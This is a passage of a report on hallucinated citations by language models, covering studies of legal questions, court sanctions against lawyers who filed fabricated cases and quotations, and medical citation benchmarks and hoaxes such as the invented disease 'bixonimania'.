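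The 14 kinds of question ranged from whether a case exists to what its central holding is. The researchers checked the answers to nine of them against existing records. They had no such records for the other five, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. Because a model can repeat the same mistake, this method gives only a minimum error rate. On the questions with recorded answers, the overall error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

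In one question, the researchers gave each model the name and citation of a case and asked who wrote the opinion. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong name when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 81.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
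| Llama 2 | 88.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |

Even the Supreme Court results are poor. GPT-4 named the right justice at most 20% of the time. Someone who knew only the period and picked a justice at random would be right about 11% of the time, since the Court has had nine justices for most of its history.

All four models almost always named the correct court for Supreme Court cases, but the citation in the question revealed the answer, because citations to the Court's decisions contain "U.S.", the abbreviation for the series that publishes them. Citations to appeals court and district court decisions don't identify the particular court, and GPT-4 named the wrong appeals court 49% of the time and the wrong district court 83% of the time.

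As with scientific papers, the models did best on famous cases. Among Supreme Court decisions, errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth, except in Llama 2. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases. Llama 2 also named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions.

When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly for a quotation from an appeals court decision, its error rate was 0%, but when they first showed it a few worked examples, the rate was 100%. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.1% to 63.7%. These results contradict their report of no substantial difference between the two methods. They counted a refusal as no error, so the models had probably declined to quote anything until the examples led them to make something up. A lawyer who pastes in a sample brief and asks for more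 in the same style might also lead a model to invent quotations.

### A dissent that nobody wrote

The researchers also asked the model about a judge's dissent in a real case where that judge, also real, had not written one. In a second test, they asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it had never overruled. The table shows how often each model answered as if the false premise were true.

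| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, courts of appeals | False overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Llama 2, the worst model on ordinary questions, looks nearly perfect on questions with a false premise. But it often rejected the premise by claiming that the case or the judge didn't exist, which Dahl and colleagues counted as a success. When they asked directly whether real cases existed, Llama 2 wrongly denied between 16% and 30% of them, depending on the court, and all of them when the prompt included a few worked examples.

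The researchers acknowledge that Llama 2's success is linked to this habit, and they argue that the questions about existence already penalise it. Even so, the 0.0% can't show that Llama 2 knew who had dissented. A user who asks about a false dissent and is told that a real case doesn't exist is still misinformed. A fairer test would count an answer as correct only if the model said that the judge wrote no dissent in the case. It would also include judges who did dissent, to catch a model that rejects everything.

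GPT-4 accepted the false dissents about twice as often as the weaker GPT-3.5, so a model with more legal knowledge isn't necessarily better at detecting a false premise. Khurana and colleagues later found that citations in a prompt had their weakest effect on legal claims, but a false dissent is assumed in the question itself and may be harder to detect than a false citation.

### Legal research tools

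Legal publishers sell research tools that search their own databases before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues, including some of the same Stanford researchers, tested the 2024 versions of the tools from the two largest publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They asked them over 200 questions and judged separately whether each answer was right and whether its sources supported it.

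Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. For example, a tool might correctly say that a tenant has 30 days to appeal but cite a real case about a different deadline. A lawyer couldn't use that case to prove the 30-day deadline in court. By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without search.

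In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers of the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina cited the study too loosely, as evidence that such tools "can regularly provide fabricated authority". The study's rates of 17–33% don't show how often the tools invent cases, because they include wrong answers and real cases that don't support the answer. They also probably no longer apply, because the publishers have changed their products since 2024.

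Models may be more useful for checking the citations in a finished brief, as the results of *Is this Citation on Point?* suggest.

### Cases that no court decided

The best-known false citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and Judge P. Kevin Castel asked for copies. The passenger's lawyers then submitted what looked like the text of the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated that too and attributed it to real judges. Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge they had falsely named as an author.

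*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a reference to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers.

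Three years later, lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), broke this rule. Judge Sharion Aycock of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi couldn't find six of the decisions cited in the briefs, four for the city and two for Withers. She raised the problem on her own initiative.

One of the six was "Buckner v. Walker, No. 1:19-CV-146-SA-DAS". Case numbers in this district end with the initials of the assigned judges, and "SA" stands for Sharion Aycock. The city's brief, which was submitted to Aycock, had apparently attributed to her a decision she never made.

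Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who vouched for them. In June 2026 Aycock sanctioned all four.

| Lawyer | What the lawyer did | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, for Withers | Drafted a brief with an AI program and didn't check the cases | $2,500 fine, two-year ban from the district's federal court, course on AI and legal ethics |
| Williams, for the city | Used an AI research tool and didn't check the cases, although her firm required it | $3,500 fine, two-year ban |
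| Local lawyer for Withers | Discussed the drafts but didn't check the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
| Local lawyer for the city | Let Williams sign for him without reading the briefs | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

Wilson said she hadn't known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock didn't believe her. Williams's explanation made things worse. She first said her research tool covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock questioned this, Williams said the tool was supposed to cover Mississippi.

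Williams also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock dismissed this as irrelevant, quoting an Alabama judge who had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck". That judge had added that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking. Another reason to reject the defence is that a judge can't follow a precedent that doesn't exist, so somebody has to find a real one. In the meantime, the other side may have spent hours looking for the fake.

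Both clients suffered for their lawyers' mistakes. Aycock had already cancelled the trial, and they now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

### Real cases, false quotations

A citation to a real decision can be just as misleading as a citation to a fake one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts tend to distinguish "trickier" misstatements of what a real case decided from fake cases and from fake quotations attributed to real cases. In this report's terms, a fake case is a fabricated reference, a fake quotation is a misattribution, and a misstated decision is an unsupported citation. One filing can contain several of these errors. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case in which a brief cited 13 fake cases and attached invented quotations to eight real ones.

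The court decisions at issue in *Fivehouse* were all real. Derence Fivehouse had challenged a change in which drugs the US military's health programme covers, and he wanted the court to consider documents beyond the official record. A government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, opposed this in a brief he had drafted with AI.

Renfer's brief quoted a 2009 appeals court decision as holding that review "is limited to" the official record. The real sentence reads "typically limited", and the passage then explains why courts often look beyond the record in environmental cases. The misquotation makes a rule with exceptions look absolute. The brief also attributed a quotation to a second decision that does not contain it, and cited page 296 of a third, which ends on page 295.

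Fivehouse pointed out the errors. Renfer told the court he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft, and he admitted using AI only when Numbers questioned him under oath. He said he had panicked after overwriting his own draft, but he had filed the brief a week before it was due. Numbers found that he had knowingly submitted false material. Renfer had already lost his job, so Numbers limited the sanction to a public reprimand.

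Numbers also disagreed with Aycock about how Rule 11 applies. He thought that Renfer's legal arguments were valid despite the false quotations, and so he relied on the court's general power to punish abuse of its process. Aycock held that correct law is no defence under Rule 11. The choice can matter because the general power ordinarily requires proof of bad faith, while a careless lawyer can break Rule 11 in good faith. (Numbers cites Rule 11(b)(3) for wording that is in Rule 11(b)(2), a slip that any reader can correct.)

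False descriptions can also survive a correction. In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations and legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but he had removed only the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. This turned false quotations into unsupported citations, which are harder to spot. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, although his clients had won.

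### Penalties and candour

Most of the fines are small by lawyers' standards, but other penalties can do more damage to a career. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026 for citing nonexistent cases and invented quotations, which they had defended as typos. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in costs.

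Judges are more lenient with lawyers who admit the mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for hallucinated citations and evasive answers, as Coale (2026) describes in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. A public defender in North Carolina who reported her own false citations was simply allowed to file a corrected document.

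Courts don't treat local lawyers consistently. Judge Aycock fined both local lawyers and removed them from the case. In a similar case in Delaware, a federal judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

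Numbers thinks that courts will have to impose harsher penalties to deter lawyers. Wilson filed more hallucinated citations in a bankruptcy case two months after apologising to Aycock in person, but Aycock hadn't yet sanctioned her. Her record therefore shows that a public hearing wasn't enough to deter her, but it doesn't show that harsher penalties are needed.

### What 2,334 cases can show

In April 2025 the French researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He logged 462 for the first quarter of that year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

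According to his notes to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin normally counts a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and he doesn't try to track all fake citations.

The number of cases he records, C, therefore depends on much more than how often models make mistakes. Roughly,

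$$C=N\,u\,e\,d\,r,$$

where N is the number of court filings, u is the share written with AI, e is the share of those that contain hallucinated material, d is the share of these that somebody notices, and r is the share of noticed cases that a judge writes about and Charlotin finds. If twice as many people use AI and the models make half as many errors, C stays the same.

False authorities could easily go undetected. The fake cases in *Withers* were discovered because Aycock looked for them. Many judges don't have time to check every citation, and false descriptions of real cases take longest to check. The database therefore gives a minimum number of affected cases and doesn't measure the risk in a typical brief.

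Charlotin attributes this year's decline mainly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The fourth quarter had over five weeks left, and decisions take time to reach the database. Judges may also have stopped writing about minor cases, or lawyers may have become more careful. A fall in fake cases could also hide a rise in subtler errors.

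Counts from different countries are also hard to compare. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 in the database in October, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court records there are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 cases by late October, but it includes suspected ones.

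Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. This may well be because they make more mistakes than lawyers do, but they may also use chatbots more often or face opponents who check their citations more carefully. The database also contains some errors. A researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) examined 117 American entries labeled as involving lawyers or their staff and found that two involved self-represented people and one was a duplicate.

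Charlotin thinks that there aren't many such cases, "all things considered". Courts handle millions of cases a year, so he is right that known incidents are rare. His data can't show how many false authorities go unnoticed. Researchers could estimate that number by drawing a random sample of briefs and checking every citation and quotation against the original decisions. They would also need briefs from before 2022 for comparison, because lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots.

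### Whether to require disclosure

Some judges have required litigants to disclose their use of AI. In April 2025, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered one litigant to attach a sworn statement to any future filing he prepared with generative AI. He had to name the tool, identify the passages it had produced, and confirm that a person had checked that every citation was accurate and supported the point. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, lists a similar one for a litigant who had admitted to having little experience with legal research.

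Critics object that such rules duplicate existing duties. A lawyer who signs a brief already vouches for its legal claims, whether any mistakes come from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a bad memory. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule for AI in 2023 but decided in 2024 not to adopt it, and the court punished the lawyer in *Fletcher* without such a rule.

A disclosure rule also depends on the honesty of the people it is meant to catch. Renfer concealed his use of AI even after a judge had ordered him to explain the false quotations. Careful lawyers would have to disclose even harmless uses, such as shortening a paragraph, and a judge who received hundreds of these notices would learn little from them.

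The case for disclosure is stronger when someone may not understand the risk. A person without a lawyer may never have heard of Rule 11 or of invented cases, and having to state on a form whether they have looked up every case would at least warn them. Disclosure could also help colleagues. The two local lawyers in *Withers* didn't know their partners had used AI, though both admitted they should have checked the briefs anyway.

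The most useful part of Will's order is probably the requirement to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for. That requirement would make sense for any brief, whether or not AI was used, but it only works if someone does the checking. The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa reports that the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking them himself.

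## Sources behind medical answers

A doctor who reads a chatbot's answer between appointments has to check it alone, whereas in a lawsuit the other side has a reason to look up every citation. The doctor needs to confirm that the cited study exists and see which patients it applies to, because many medical statements are true only of certain patients.

A language model wrote that among people with two copies of a certain gene variant, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women have documented disease from iron overload. A doctor who applied the men's figure to a woman would overstate her risk more than twentyfold.

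A study's design and date matter too. A trial that randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo is better evidence that the drug works than a study of people who chose to take it. A new guideline may reverse an old one. In a small test in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* (2026), GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022–2023, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cited ones from 2021–2022. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent sources, but one of its references didn't exist.

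*When fluency outpaces provenance* (October 2026) proposes asking whether a source is adequate for the user's situation and for what they intend to do, in addition to checking that it exists and supports the claim.

### A correct dose from the wrong trial

Suppose a 90 kg man with severe kidney disease gets an infection. His doctor asks a chatbot about lumeracin, an antibiotic invented for this example. The chatbot replies, "Lumeracin 250 mg twice a day is safe and effective," and cites Osei (2019). The dose is right for this patient, but Osei tested it in children with healthy kidneys. The chatbot doesn't mention Ferreira (2023), who tested the same dose in adults with severe kidney disease.

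During steady treatment, the average level of a drug in the blood is

$$C=\frac{F\,D}{CL\cdot\tau},$$

where D is the dose, F is the share of it that reaches the blood, τ is the time between doses, and CL is the clearance, which measures how fast the body removes the drug. A healthy adult needs 500 mg of lumeracin. The children and the man both clear it half as fast, so 250 mg gives them the same level.

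| | Osei (2019), cited | Ferreira (2023), not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children of about 30 kg, healthy kidneys | Adults with severe kidney disease |
| Why 250 mg is enough | Small bodies clear the drug slowly | Damaged kidneys clear the drug slowly |
| Serious side effects | 1% | 8% |
| Blood tests | None needed | Weekly |

If the doctor only copies the dose, the wrong source does no harm. But if she also uses Osei's paper to decide on monitoring, she would order no blood tests. If she notices the children's weight, she may scale the dose up to 750 mg for a man three times as heavy, which would give him three times the intended level.

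Osei's paper fully supports the chatbot's sentence, but the paper doesn't match the patient. A checker has to know about both to find the mismatch.

### How SourceCheckup tests support

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, tested whether the sources that models cite support their medical claims. They downloaded 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs (a Reddit forum for medical questions). GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. The researchers put the 1,200 questions to five models and asked for short answers with sources.

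The SourceCheckup system used GPT-4 to split each answer into separate statements and compare each statement with every page the answer cited. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it.

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
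| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The four models without search probably invented most of their dead links. The researchers looked up a sample of these links in a web archive and found archived pages for at most 6.5% of any model's sampled links.

Search almost eliminated dead links, but about 30% of statements still had no support. Much of this shortfall has a simple cause. GPT-4 with search gave no source at all in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for sources, and this counted against it. If those answers contained about as many statements as the others, then among answers with sources, at least

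$$\frac{0.694}{0.80}\approx 87\%$$

of statements had support. Omitted attribution would then account for most of the shortfall, and unsupported citations for the rest.

To check GPT-4's judgments, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority is less erratic than one person. GPT-4's average agreement with the individual doctors was also about 85%, so it did about as well as another doctor would. Doctors also separately checked 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and agreed with it on 105.

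SourceCheckup's rule for matching statements with sources is lenient. A claim passes if any page in the list supports it, even if a doctor who clicked on the claim's own footnote would land on the wrong page and find no support for it. SourceCheckup also doesn't test whether a source fits a particular patient, so the chatbot's sentence about lumeracin would pass.

The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. A question written from a Mayo Clinic page has at least one page that answers it, while people on Reddit ask more open-ended questions, some of which may start from a false premise. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what patients get when they describe their own problems.

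*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, covers seven models and 800 questions. The newer GPT-4o with web search did no better than GPT-4 had. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

### Missing and incorrect references

SourceCheckup can't detect when an answer leaves out a relevant trial. Researchers can use systematic reviews to test for such omissions, because reviewers try to find every study that meets criteria set in advance. With the human reviewers' list as an answer key, researchers can count the studies a chatbot misses as well as the ones it makes up. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ChatGPT and Google's Bard,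 since renamed Gemini, could replicate the results of reviews done by people. The versions tested are now several generations old.

Newer chatbots still make mistakes in references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) compared the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed records and found 49.34% entirely correct. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability because they didn't check whether the cited papers supported the recommendations. But they also counted a citation as incorrect if it misspelled a name, and a surgeon could still find the right trial from such a citation, so the share of useful citations could be higher or lower than 49.34%.

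*Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) tested nine chatbots on surgical information. Four of them, including the standard version of ChatGPT-5, gave no references by default. All nine gave them when asked, but Naboulsi's experiment with open models suggests that asking for references can also lead to more invented ones when a model can't search.

### One invented detail in a patient's notes

Doctors also give chatbots information, and some of it may be wrong. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or disease. HealthDay reports that these included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Unlike the claims in Khurana and colleagues' benchmark, the made-up details had no citation. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the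 made-up detail.

This happened in 50% to about 82% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers added a line to the prompt warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, the average across the six models fell from 66% to 44%. According to Medical Economics (2025), GPT-4o was the best of the six by default, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%.

In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, says the warning cut errors "nearly in half". This understates the drop for GPT-4o but overstates the average drop, which was a third. Even with the warning, the models elaborated on the invented detail in more than 40% of their answers.

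Every case contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also makes models doubt real but rare diseases. A doctor with an unusual patient would need to know that before adding such a warning to every prompt.

A model that elaborates on an invented detail makes the same mistake as one that discusses which lamps Petra Holm would recommend, although an invented detail isn't a false attribution. In a clinic, the error may start with a misheard word or a typo in the notes, and the chatbot's fluent explanation could then make it look like a finding.

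### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, Sweden, invented a disease called "bixonimania" and gave it sources by putting two fake reports about it on a preprint server. Its supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes after too much time at a screen, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that presented the disease as real.

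Copilot was already describing the disease in April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so it may have found the text online.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then repeated the error, citing the fake preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. Until then, a doctor who doubted a chatbot's answer could have found two preprints and a journal article that mentioned the disease, all of them based on one person's invention.

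A database lookup would have found the fake preprints, and they supported what the chatbots wrote, so SourceCheckup would have passed a statement that cited them. Only someone who asked whether the preprints were good evidence would have caught the problem. Osmanovic Thunström told *Scientific American* that she had not expected models to give preprints so much weight, since anyone can post almost anything as one.

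Correcting the record only partly helps. The server has removed both preprints, but this doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Publishers can also be slow to act. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that, by the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the papers it found with invented references.

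Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, and many news articles describe the hoax. Newer models will probably call it fake because of this coverage, so a correct answer about bixonimania is only weak evidence that they would recognise the next hoax.

### Search assistants for doctors

Many doctors now use tools built for medicine, which search the literature before answering. OpenEvidence, the most thoroughly tested of these this year, receives over a million questions a day from American doctors. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), it was the only AI tool tested that returned no invented citations. PubMed found 31 relevant papers that none of the AI tools did, and Claude found 21 that no other tool did, so searching with only one tool would have missed many relevant papers.

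*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with three general models, all with web search, on 620 real questions from doctors. In each comparison, a doctor in the relevant specialty chose the better of two answers on five criteria, without knowing which system had written which. The table shows the share of comparisons each system won minus the share it lost.

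| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points | +29.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points | −13.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points | +3.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points | −19.4 points |

OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources. But the main analysis used only ratings from doctors who saw the answers without citations and had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned. Results were similar among other doctors who saw the citations. The median comparison took about two minutes, too little time to read the papers behind two answers. Doctors who judged the same pair of answers also barely agreed on which was easier to verify. The study is therefore weak evidence of whether the citations are right, though it is good evidence of which answers doctors prefer.

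OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and ran the survey, although outside researchers analysed the results. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from an independent benchmark.

Feng and colleagues mention another study that found the opposite, with general models beating OpenEvidence on several measures. In that study, 12 doctors judged answers to questions from a hospital's own version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of tool that the questions came from did better, perhaps because doctors use different tools for different questions. Neither study shows whether a specialised assistant would have cited Ferreira instead of Osei.

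### Harm to patients and checks by doctors

No study seems to have measured harm to patients from wrong attributions. The closest evidence concerns wrong advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

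A similar trial could isolate the effect of the source. Every doctor would see the same correct dose, but half would see the right study cited for it and half the wrong one. The researchers would then compare what the doctors did next, such as which blood tests they ordered. The cases would still be invented. Measuring real injuries would be much harder, because patient records rarely show which paper a doctor had in mind.

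Having a doctor review the answer doesn't guarantee good references. In *Evolving Consultation*, eye doctors answered questions with help from GPT-4o, and 44% of the references in their answers were invented, compared with 5% in GPT-4o's own answers. The researchers didn't test this difference statistically, and the doctors may have replaced ordinary textbook references with ones that looked stronger.

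*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, who said that they check a chatbot's answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or ask it further questions. These checks may expose a strange recommendation, but they are unlikely to reveal that a sensible one is based on the wrong trial. Some doctors also looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security.

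When an answer would change a patient's treatment, it is safer for the doctor to start by opening the source and finding the passage that supports the claim. She can then see who took part in the study, what dose they received, how the study was designed and when it took place, and compare these details with her patient. In the lumeracin example, the participants' ages alone would reveal the problem.

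A doctor who doesn't recognize a disease or test in a chatbot's answer should search for it outside the chatbot. The doctor should also check where each mention comes from, because several papers may rely on the same preprint. For a dose, the drug's official label or a current guideline is usually a better place to start than a single trial.

Few doctors have time to do this for every answer. Developers could make it quicker by showing each study's population and year beside its citation. A label reading "children, 2019" next to the dose of lumeracin would have warned the doctor before she opened the paper.
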